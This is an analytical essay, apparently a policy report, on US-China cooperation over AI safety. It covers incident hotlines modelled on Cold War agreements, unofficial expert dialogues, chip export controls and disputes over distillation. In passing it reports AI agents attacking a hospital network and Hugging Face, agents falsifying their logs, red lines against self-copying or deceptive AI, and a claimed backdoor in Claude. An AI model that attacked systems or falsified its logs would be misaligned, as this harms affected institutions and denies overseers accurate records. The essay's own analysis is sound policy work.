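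During the Six-Day War in June 1967, Israeli forces mistakenly attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American planes were flying towards the ship to investigate. Soviet forces nearby might otherwise have thought the United States was joining the war. Johnson knew where the planes were and why, whereas on 13 July OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked anyone.

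The 1971 US-Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents went further than a telephone line by creating duties. Each side had to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and could lead to war. Each also had to report unidentified objects on its missile warning systems if they could lead to war. The country whose weapon was involved had to try to make it harmless or destroy it, and either country could ask the other for information.

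Two of these terms would suit an AI channel. The word "unexplained" let a government send a message before it knew the cause, and the right to ask would have covered the Chinese hospital. But governments owned the nuclear weapons and counted them carefully, while neither Washington nor Beijing has a list of every AI agent its companies are running.

The Incidents at Sea agreement of 1972 dealt with frequent, smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been following each other closely and sometimes colliding. The agreement required captains to keep clear of each other, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks, and officers from the two navies met every year to review what had happened. The officers knew the subject, could discuss particular manoeuvres, and kept the arrangement going through some of the worst years of the Cold War. There are fewer agreed rules for AI that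 such meetings could enforce, but engineers could start by discussing real failures and develop rules from them.

### What happened to the US-China lines

The United States and China have had crisis lines for years, but the lines have a poor record. Elmgren and Koh write that calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island in 2001. China also did not use the Defense Telephone Link, a line between the two militaries, during Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 or the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

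China never formally suspended the telephone link, but after Pelosi's visit it cancelled several sets of military talks, which made the link useless in practice. A government can show displeasure by not answering a call, so the line is most likely to fail during political crises, when the two sides need it most.

The Defense Telephone Link is also slow, because a call needs 48 hours' notice. If Beijing had requested one on the morning of 11 July, the call would have taken place on the last day of the attack. The article in Lawfare suggests either a separate AI hotline or an agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing lines. The second option would be quicker to set up, but calls would still need 48 hours' notice and would still often go unanswered.

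This history is the main reason Elmgren and Koh want civilian agencies to run the channel. They think military bodies are especially likely to stop talking when relations worsen. Godek and Elmgren, however, use a military arrangement, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, as a model because regular meetings and a narrow subject have helped the two countries sustain it. Politics has still disrupted it, as when China's foreign ministry cancelled the agreement's meetings, among others, in 2022.

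The military talks have since recovered. The maritime group met in Hawaii in May 2026 and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, where it reviewed the rules for encounters at sea and in the air and chose topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Senior commanders are also talking again after a two-year freeze. But The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reported on 3 December that work on the promised accident-prevention memorandum has been slow, partly because US administration officials disagree.

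Civilian control would protect the AI channel from some of this, though probably not from a serious crisis over Taiwan or a breakdown of the trade talks.

### Why a sender may stay silent

A company that reports an accident may face lawsuits, investigations and a falling share price. Its government may fear that reporting the accident will lead to demands for compensation or reveal a weakness. Both may hope that nobody traces the incident to them. After the explosion at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government made no public announcement for two days, until radiation had set off alarms at a nuclear plant in Sweden.

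Companies would be more likely to report incidents if the law required it within a fixed time, particularly if hiding an incident carried a much heavier penalty than causing one by accident. The two governments could agree that a notice is not an admission of legal liability and that the receiver will not publish it. Triolo thinks the channel's survival in tense periods would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. At first, a short message identifying the systems in danger may be enough, without the model's name or test details.

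Elmgren and Koh want notification to be voluntary, which makes the channel easier to accept but does little to help either side interpret the other's silence. Under the 1971 agreement, a side that said nothing about a serious accident broke a promise. If Washington says nothing through a voluntary channel, Beijing cannot tell whether no accident has happened, Washington is unaware of one, or Washington has decided not to mention it. A duty to report a very small class of incidents, such as damage to hospitals or power grids, might be worth the harder negotiation.

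Regular use would also make it less embarrassing to send a notice, because one more message does not look like an admission of fault if officials already exchange a list of minor incidents every month. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thinks the most realistic early goal is a conversation about how each country sees the risks.

### Why a receiver may doubt a true warning

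Christopher LaRoche argues in a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, summarised by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical failure as an attack. An apology from the suspected attacker may not prevent this, because a government that had deliberately attacked a hospital network, for example, would also want its rival to think it was an accident.

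A calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose Chinese officials at first put the chance of an accident at 30%. They think that Washington would report a real accident 90% of the time, and that after a deliberate attack it would falsely claim an accident 80% of the time. Once the message arrives, the chance of an accident becomes

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%.

The message has barely changed their minds, because a liar would probably have sent it too. Now suppose it includes details so hard to fake that Washington would manage to send such a message after only 10% of deliberate attacks. The chance that the incident was an accident rises to about 79%. If American caution about secrets meant that only half of real accidents produced such a detailed message, the chance would still be about 68%.

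The sender therefore needs to include information the receiver can check. The hospital's engineers could compare a list of times and affected machines with their own records. Washington could announce that the agents would stop at a certain hour, and Chinese engineers could see whether they did. An outside investigation would make the account somewhat more credible, as METR's did for OpenAI, though Beijing might want at least one investigator who was not American. None of this would prove what Washington had intended, and a demand to inspect OpenAI's servers would raise the much harder problems of formal verification.

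Chinese officials who had received two years of accurate notices about small failures would also have some reason to believe a notice about a large one, and they would probably know the American engineer who sent it. A government could try to build that trust in order to exploit it later, but it would have to reveal many real failures first.

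## What do unofficial dialogues achieve?

The United States and China held no official dialogue on AI between the Geneva talks of May 2024 and the New York meeting of September 2026, but American and Chinese experts kept meeting. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites Concordia AI's count of 12 unofficial dialogues between China and the West. Some participants think these meetings helped bring about the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, and the public record partly supports this view.

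### How a dialogue works

The best-documented dialogue began in Beijing in July 2019, when the Brookings Institution suggested regular talks on AI and national security to a former Chinese vice foreign minister. Brookings and Tsinghua CISS held the first round that October. Private funding has come from the Minderoo Foundation and the Berggruen Institute. By January 2025, the teams had met eleven times, in third countries or, during the pandemic, online. That month, several members described the talks in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, led the American team. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, has taken part from the start.

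Confidentiality rules vary between dialogues. Many policy meetings follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Others are off the record but end with a public text, such as the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025), from a four-day meeting in Beijing. The Brookings-Tsinghua teams published nothing for the first few years. Chris Meserole, who helped found the dialogue, says this privacy and the dinners between sessions did much to build trust.

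Before the early rounds, each team also wrote memos on how AI systems fail. Meserole thinks these were among the most useful things they did. If each side believes the other doesn't understand the dangers, it expects the other to rush and has a reason to cut corners too. A competent memo from the other side weakens that reason, though it shows only what the experts understand, not what their military will do.

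The teams also played war games, many of them designed by Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution. She wrote scenarios about accidents that could have happened to either country, and sometimes put Americans and Chinese on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and she found that their choices showed which dangers each side feared most.

A separate dialogue in Thailand in May 2024 used a similar game. In it, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". According to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), the players quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident. An American participant says this persuaded the Chinese side to go beyond broad principles, and the group began drafting standards for testing AI weapons and investigating accidents.

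The American members of that group met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to meet them again afterwards. One former official said he and his colleagues could also "debrief over a beer" with people they used to work with. He could only hope the Chinese members did the same. Edelman, who has also worked in government, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that officials have no time for hundred-hour discussions or fifty-page studies, but they can take an idea from people who do and deny any connection with it if it goes badly.

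### The scientists' dialogues

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together computer scientists and some governance specialists. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Zhang Ya-Qin convened the first meeting. The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit that takes no money from AI companies, organises the series. Each meeting ends with a joint statement.

| Meeting | What the statement asked for |
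|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines, including a ban on AI that copies itself or deceives its makers |
| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency agreements between states, and research on how to verify safety claims |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Proof of safety from developers, and red lines that others can verify |
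| London, April 2026 | Joint action against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse |

The London statement is the most specific. It warned that within a year, attackers with few resources would have some of the hacking abilities of a state. The full text, in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), asks governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. It also asks developers of open-weight models to filter the most dangerous biological knowledge from the training data.

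The scientists have had good access to Chinese officials. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the organisers' own website, reports that officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines in 2024, and that the scientists presented their next statement from China to officials and company executives in 2025. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) confirms that the city's Party secretary met Geoffrey Hinton, a participant, on 24 July 2025, during the Shanghai dialogue. But it describes the visitors as guests of the World AI Conference, and the meeting does not show that anyone's views changed.

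Concordia AI connects many of these people. In July 2026 it held a safety forum at the Shanghai conference, where speakers included Bengio, Zhou Bowen and the UN technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill, according to its newsletter. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, has more often studied Chinese institutions and advised on whom to talk to. Its research suggests that unofficial exchanges may have had some influence within China. It traces the China AI Safety and Development Association to experts who spent years promoting AI safety in China while taking part in international meetings and statements (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Those experts also responded to domestic priorities, so the foreign influence is hard to isolate.

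In *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, Matt Sheehan of Carnegie expects domestic decisions to do more for safety, at least for now, than any agreement between the two countries. If he is right, a dialogue that never produces a joint statement could still be useful if Chinese scientists take home a better test and persuade their own regulator to use it.

### The route to the nuclear statement

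In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had already agreed on the same principle. Their organisers wrote in Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, published seven months earlier on 5 April 2024, that humans must control the final decision.

Kahl said in January 2025 that the group was proud the presidents had endorsed the principle, but he did not claim that the group had persuaded them. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, went further and credited the progress to the teams' shared glossary of AI terms. That is unlikely, because the glossary came out only in August 2024. Sullivan writes that officials negotiated the statement for more than a year, so their talks must have begun long before the glossary was published.

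In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Edelman gives credit to both unofficial and official talks. He recalls that some serious defence officials in each capital once suspected the other side of giving AI a role in or close to nuclear launch decisions. In his account, people outside government kept the discussion going while official contact was scarce, and quiet diplomacy then sped it up. His account is plausible, but he took part in the dialogue himself and names no official whom it persuaded.

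Washington did not need much persuading to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. Its February 2023 declaration on military AI included a promise to do so, which it had already made with Britain and France. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) reports that the Americans later removed the passage because some other countries weren't ready to sign it. By the Woodside summit, the White House wanted to raise the subject with Beijing. The leaders set up no formal talks on it, and Biden's aides said Sullivan would discuss it with Wang Yi, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms* reports that a State Department official publicly asked China and Russia to make a similar promise in May 2024.

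Beijing's agreement is harder to explain. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, says that Chinese officials are suspicious of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so agreeing would mean differing openly from Moscow. Five years of private discussion could have reassured Chinese officials that the idea was not a trap, but Sullivan doesn't say so. He calls unofficial talks valuable but no substitute for governments.

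The governments may also have needed little persuading. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that each government wanted human control for its own reasons, and that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce it. Joe Wang, a former US National Security Council official, predicted before Woodside that any agreement would be "low-hanging fruit".

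The experts' other conclusions support this view. The same April 2024 article reported that the experts agreed AI weapons should comply with the laws of war and operate under appropriate human oversight. In Lima, the leaders made a specific promise only about nuclear weapons, on which Washington had already committed itself. The governments seem to have picked the item on the experts' list that they were most willing to accept. The dialogue probably made the statement easier to reach, but there is no good evidence that the statement would have failed without it.

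A participant in the Thailand dialogue said AI would probably not have been on the agenda at Woodside without unofficial talks. He thinks officials needed to become comfortable with such a complicated subject before they could recommend it to their leaders. But AI might have reached the agenda anyway, since ChatGPT had appeared a year earlier and Biden said at the summit that almost every major leader he met wanted to discuss AI.

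### Meeting in larger groups

Chinese and American experts also meet in bodies that include many other countries. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, reviews research on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. Singer and Munga (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the second edition the largest global collaboration on AI safety. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI helped write the first edition, according to Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024).

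*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) proposes an agenda for the official dialogue that covers three kinds of risk, all taken from the report. Because scientists from both countries helped write the report, officials who start from it have less to argue about.

Singapore offers a similar meeting place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) had contributors from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry. Its subjects include how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. Government testers have had fewer chances to meet, because the international network of AI safety institutes that began in November 2024 did not include China.

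The United Nations involves more countries but has less contact with the companies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which was open to all 193 member states. An independent scientific panel wrote a report for the session. Edelman notes that when diplomats call a process intergovernmental, they generally mean that companies and civil society are not invited. The panel can give Washington and Beijing a common account of the science, but the engineers who know most about unreleased models may be missing from the discussions that follow.

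China's World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) competes more directly with American plans. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, and TechNode's *China proposes new global AI cooperation organization, headquarter planned in Shanghai* (2025) lists help for developing countries among its aims. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* counts 29 founding signatories, none of them a major Western democracy. Xiao writes that some people in Washington see WAICO as China's response to Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains. WAICO is therefore a poor place for the two governments to meet, though the Shanghai conference where China promotes it still attracts Western scientists.

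### What critics say

One criticism is that Chinese participants cannot speak freely. China Media Project warns that the Party's ambitions for AI seriously constrain Chinese scientists and companies, though it thinks they are right to seek dialogue. At the public Brookings event, someone asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared. Nobody answered at first. Schneider then said that the United States had published its policies and the group was still waiting for China's.

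However, Chinese experts disagree with each other and sometimes depart from official preferences. At the same event, Lu Chuanying of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies doubted that current methods would lead to AGI, and Xiao replied that some Chinese scientists firmly believe they will. Yao and Zhang signed the London statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). That statement says delays are particularly important for open-weight models, while Beijing has mostly encouraged releasing such models. The constraints are probably tightest on military matters. Both sides face them, since Xiao says researchers worry that attending will make later travel or exchanges harder.

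The same people also tend to meet repeatedly. The IDAIS website lists 33 signatories of the Venice statement, and 19 of them had signed at least one of the two earlier ones. Familiarity is partly the purpose, because people who have met many times can discuss a nuclear accident more frankly than strangers can. The newcomers at Venice included Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Tang Jie of Zhipu (now Z.ai).

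But a group like this can lose touch with what governments would accept. Kimmel, a former US diplomat, asked seven former American officials experienced in talks with China and six participants in unofficial AI safety work to rate twelve topics for official talks. The former officials thought only two had a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and using AI to fix flaws in open-source software. The unofficial participants were more optimistic about nearly every topic. The survey is tiny and relied largely on Kimmel's own contacts, and experience of failed talks may have made the officials too pessimistic. Still, its results are a reason to discount the experts' optimism somewhat.

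Critics also point out that the statements bind nobody. Edelman replies that experts can explore an idea because their governments can walk away from it. Official promises can be weak too. In 2015 China and the United States agreed not to steal trade secrets by hacking, and Kimmel calls that agreement short-lived and unenforceable. The criticism matters most when a government presents friendly unofficial talks as progress and uses them to put off official ones.

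The suspicion that dialogues help intelligence services is partly correct. The former official who went to Thailand said he was sure that somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans. He didn't mind, because he wanted his message to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get it there faster. His reasoning applies only to what the Americans intend to say. An engineer might mention an unpublished weakness over dinner, so people with access to secret work need stricter limits. The Brookings-Tsinghua glossary carries less risk, because for its first six terms the teams compared definitions that government agencies had already published.

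### How to tell whether a dialogue changed policy

The best evidence would be a government document, such as an internal memo or negotiating draft, in which officials adopted an idea and credited a dialogue for it. Governments usually keep such documents secret for decades. Testimony from a Chinese official would also help a lot, because most of the public claims about the nuclear statement come from the dialogue's American members and one of its funders.

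When no documents link a policy to a dialogue, a distinctive idea in the policy is better evidence of influence than an obvious one. Two governments can each decide, without any help from experts, that a machine should not start a nuclear war. China's latest safety framework covers AI that deceives its testers, as the Beijing red lines did two years before, but many researchers had described the same behaviour by the time the framework appeared. Stronger evidence would be a government adopting an unusual proposal that it had previously resisted, soon after its own experts had argued for it.

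The new AI dialogue could provide better evidence that unofficial dialogues influence governments. A few days before the Beijing summit in May 2026, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS proposed extending the Lima nuclear statement to other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing and controlling risk, according to Concordia AI's *China US launch AI dialogue*. If the two governments wrote such procedures using definitions from the glossary that the experts last updated in January 2026, the evidence of influence would be much stronger than it is for the Lima statement. Another general promise of human control would add little evidence.

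## What are the main objections to engaging China on AI safety?

Talks between experts commit nobody, but official talks can have drawbacks for a government, and critics in both countries think those drawbacks are too great. Most of their arguments relate to chips. American critics fear that Beijing will use talks to get export controls loosened, learn useful technology and slow American labs while breaking its own promises. Chinese critics suspect that American safety proposals are meant to keep China behind.

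### Will Beijing use talks to get chips?

At the 2024 talks in Switzerland, Chinese officials soon turned from AI risk to export controls, and they will probably try to do so again. Americans who want strict controls, such as John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, can also point to times when the US eased pressure on China while seeking better relations.

In September 2025 the US Commerce Department extended the restrictions of its trade blacklist, the Entity List, to any company at least half owned by firms already on it. About six weeks later, after trade negotiations with China, it suspended the change for a year (Swanson, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025). In 2026 the White House held back from blacklisting DeepSeek for helping China's military and intelligence services, because it wanted to avoid raising tensions, according to *The US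 almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence* (Collins, 2026). *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that Trump's efforts to win over Xi helped delay a new chip rule for months, while Chinese companies kept getting American chips indirectly.

The best reply is that Washington made these concessions for other reasons. It suspended the ownership rule ten months before the two governments held their first AI session in New York. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept critical minerals flowing. Those minerals give China leverage whether or not the two countries discuss rogue agents. Washington eventually issued the chip rule three days before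 the Shenzhen summit, and the summit still went ahead.

Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in Biden's White House, thinks the scandal that led Jensen Huang to resign as head of Nvidia drove the decision, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. If so, the decision is weak evidence of how firm Washington would be without such a scandal. Bessent and He Lifeng also handle both trade and AI, which makes it easy to exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. Washington could rule chips out of the AI dialogue, but China would then have less reason to attend.

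### What do the controls restrict?

BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the export controls, introduced the main chip rules in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. It said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage".

The rules covered chips shipped to Shanghai but left a large gap, because a Chinese laboratory could rent time on the same chips in Malaysia. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that its rules did not cover providing computing power as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

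The rule of 16 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power. VOA puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is enough for a lot of research, but laboratories train frontier models on many thousands of chips. Linked data centres count together, so a company cannot stay under the limit by splitting its work between them. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later rents them to a Chinese customer.

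Exporters need separate licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington thinks buyers are more likely to pass them on. Overseas data centres that already serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to get licences, according to a Reuters report cited in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*.

### How much do the controls slow China?

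The controls seem to hurt Chinese laboratories without stopping them. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 26 November 2026) reported that Z.ai was behind schedule with GLM-5.5, a model of about three trillion parameters planned for release that month. One person familiar with the matter said the new rule could push the launch into 2027. Moonshot expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to at least a year if it loses all its overseas computing power.

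These claims come from unnamed people, and the rule was only a week old, so they are mostly predictions. Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, that week. The company says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. If independent tests confirm this, better engineering can make up for some of the missing chips.

The rule could greatly reduce China's supply of advanced computing power if Washington enforces it. Before the rule came out, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected China to get nearly a third of that power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Business Times. Perfect enforcement would remove almost two-fifths of the expected supply, but the smuggling figure suggests that enforcement is far from perfect.

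China's own chips fill part of the gap. Chan told Congress that they made up nearly 41% of the country's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. The controls had kept Nvidia's best products out of that market, so the shift is weak evidence of a rapid recovery. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. According to The Straits Times, Bessent said after the Shenzhen summit that Chinese firms had ordered few of the H200 chips they were allowed to buy because China was trying to build its own. He added that China was probably many years behind.

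The controls also don't explain the whole American lead, because Chinese companies have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Chan says four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone.

### The case for a protected lead

In May 2026 Anthropic argued for tighter controls, saying that Chinese laboratories have the talent, energy and data to compete but not the chips. It said they stay close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and distilling American models. If Washington and its allies closed these routes, it argued, they might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Democracies would then set the rules for AI, and the Chinese government would take longer to get the most powerful tools for surveillance and war.

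Anthropic also argues on safety grounds that companies hurry their releases and governments hesitate to regulate when rivals are level, whereas a long lead leaves time for testing. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts but thinks they go best when the United States has a large advantage. The model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a race is more likely when rivals are nearly equal, gives the safety argument some support.

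Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, because it competes with cheap Chinese models. The argument also gives no reason to expect Washington to use the extra time for safety, and the people Zilan Qian spoke to there could not say how large a lead would be enough.

A rival that is falling behind may also take greater risks. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo argues that Beijing might act against Taiwan when it otherwise would not if it thought American companies were close to AGI and were using chips made there. He also thinks US export controls have blocked progress on international safety rules, which cannot work without China.

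Triolo is less convincing when he says that China's leading AI companies have little or no connection with its military. Anthropic says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and American officials nearly blacklisted DeepSeek on similar grounds. But a company with military customers can still be mostly civilian, so the controls also affect a lot of ordinary business.

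The export controls have also discouraged safety research, probably unintentionally. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China #3*, Nathan Labenz says American safety organisations repeatedly told him that they avoided joint work with Chinese researchers because someone might present it as an export violation. They feared their own government more than Beijing. Chinese researchers told him they could not understand why no American would work with them. Labenz thinks some of the legal advice is too cautious, and he wants Washington to state that the chip rules do not cover safety research, which would take little effort and would not give China any chips.

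Chan takes a position between Anthropic and Triolo. He supports selective controls and thinks they have slowed China for now. But he warns that they have also pushed Chinese labs to work with Huawei and other local chipmakers on systems that exclude American technology. Labenz fears that such a split would leave each country less sure of what the other can do.

### Did Chinese laboratories copy American models?

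The dispute over distillation escalated in July 2026, after Moonshot presented Kimi K3. The Indian Express' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of copying Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. China has also made an accusation about the safety of Claude, which Xiao describes.

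| Claim | Who makes it | Support for it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude had more than 3.4 million exchanges linked to Moonshot, which used hundreds of fraudulent accounts | Anthropic, February 2026 | The company's own count, from its own records |
| Moonshot distilled Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3 | Kratsios, July 2026 | Information that he says the government holds; Moonshot credits its own changes to the model's architecture |
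| Moonshot acquired servers with restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand | Kratsios, July 2026 | The same; he thought it likely that they were for training |
| Claude contains a backdoor | China's National Vulnerability Database | The database's own finding, after which Alibaba banned Claude internally |

Large-scale distillation is fairly well documented. OpenAI and Google have described similar campaigns, and Anthropic cites an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet that calls distillation a "back door" that Chinese labs depend on. The specific charge about Kimi K3 is much less certain. Anthropic made its count in February, before it released Fable 5, so the count is not evidence that Moonshot copied that model. Moonshot also presented K3 only weeks after Fable 5 came out, which left little time to use Fable 5 for more than the last stages of training. Chan adds that distillation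 can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in Chinese papers.

It is also unclear whether distillation is illegal. It breaks the American companies' terms of use, but Anthropic wants Congress to clarify that distillation campaigns are against the law, which suggests that current law is ambiguous. Labenz finds the complaint somewhat hypocritical, since these companies trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing.

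Bessent threatened to impose financial sanctions on the Chinese companies and add them to the Entity List, which could cut Moonshot off from American chips, software and cloud services. China's commerce ministry replied that the accusations had no factual or legal basis, called them "AI hegemonism" and threatened countermeasures.

Strengthening one's own defences may work better than sanctions. In Semafor's *US says China's Moonshot stole from Anthropic*, the technology editor argues for this approach because you "can't stop software at the border". There is now some evidence for this view, since one of the people who spoke about Z.ai's delayed model blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation.

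Washington has also restricted access to American models directly. By Labenz's account, the administration said in June 2026 that only US citizens could use Fable, and Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone. According to his programme notes, the suspension also covered Mythos, but the notes refer to a correction, so the details need some caution. Labenz does not link the order to distillation, but he thinks it alarmed foreign users by showing that Washington could cut them off at any time, and it probably made open Chinese models more attractive to them.

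### Is safety a way to hold China back?

Americans' own statements give Chinese officials grounds to suspect that the United States wants to keep China behind in AI. Bessent has said he doubts the talks would be happening if China were ahead. Anthropic wants both safety dialogue and a growing American lead. Labenz points out that the reasons for the chip controls have changed. The controls were first meant to keep advanced AI from China's military, then to stop Chinese companies from building frontier models, and now to limit how many AI agents those companies can run. The latest reason sounds to him like an attempt to keep the Chinese public down, and he says China's history of foreign domination makes its leaders especially unwilling to depend on others for technology.

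The timing in November made this worse. In September Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but Washington issued its chip rule in the week of the Shenzhen summit. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, though it also called for talks, and said the rule broke understandings between the two leaders, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The AI passages of the September texts contain no promises about chips, so the ministry may have been referring to the tacit bargain over minerals.

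But the suspicion is much more justified for some proposals than for others. A worldwide cap on computing power at today's levels would freeze the American lead, and China would have good reason to refuse it. A promise to report an agent that has broken into a hospital's computer systems takes nothing away from Chinese companies, and it would also bind American companies, whose agents have caused most of the known incidents. China's safety framework also lists many of the dangers that Americans want to discuss. If Beijing thinks the American agenda is slanted, it can propose another. Xiao notes that Beijing has not yet publicly set out clear aims and has left Washington to shape most of the discussion.

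### Does China keep its promises?

The most useful test is probably the agreement on commercial hacking that President Barack Obama and Xi announced on 25 September 2015. Each government promised not to "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking to help its own companies. They also set up a hotline and regular ministerial talks on cybercrime. The promise did not cover ordinary espionage, which both countries intended to continue.

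FireEye, an American security company, tracked 72 hacking groups that it suspected of working from China. In June 2016 it reported that they were breaking into fewer than ten networks a month, down from about 60 in early 2013. The decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. FireEye suggested several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the military, public exposure of the hackers, and American pressure. The United States had charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and it was preparing sanctions in the weeks before Xi's visit.

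The restraint did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later American prosecutors charged two hackers, whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security, with a long campaign against technology companies.

People still disagree about whether the agreement worked, partly because counts of break-ins include only those that were detected. Some of the decline may reflect hackers getting better at avoiding detection, since the work seems to have moved from the military to the more skilful Ministry of State Security. It is also hard to tell whether a theft broke the agreement, because that depends on its purpose. Hackers may copy a jet engine design for the air force but not for a state company that builds airliners, and the same company may build both military and civilian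 aircraft.

Beijing probably did hold back on hacking for a while, when the United States could detect much of it and had made a believable threat to punish it, but it would be too confident to call the promise either a success or a fraud. By 2018 the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less to lose by breaking it. A promise on AI would likely follow the same pattern. Beijing would have more reason to keep a promise to report accidents that damage foreign computers than a promise not to train a certain kind of model in secret, because the victims would notice the accidents anyway.

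### What can experts safely share?

One objection to discussing safety methods with Chinese engineers is that the methods may have unexpected uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, began partly as a way to make AI safer. OpenAI later used it to turn a program that continued text into ChatGPT. Americans who refuse such discussions can reasonably say that nobody knows which of today's safety methods will have similar uses.

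But not engaging China also has risks. Chan warns that an attacker could split a dangerous project between American and Chinese models so that neither company sees enough to be suspicious. Help can also come from the Chinese side. Xiao says an open model from Z.ai helped contain the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face. And a Chinese company can learn more about improving its models by asking Claude millions of questions than by attending a seminar on how to test them.

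A practical rule is to ask whether the knowledge would make the other side's next model better at ordinary work. Two kinds of knowledge mostly pass this test:

- **Accounts of failures.** An engineer who hears that OpenAI's agents falsified their logs can keep a copy where agents cannot change it, which makes the system safer but no more capable.
- **Testing procedures.** Developers can explain how long they test a model, whether they remove its safeguards first, and which results would make them delay a release, all without handing over the test questions.

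Two others fail it:

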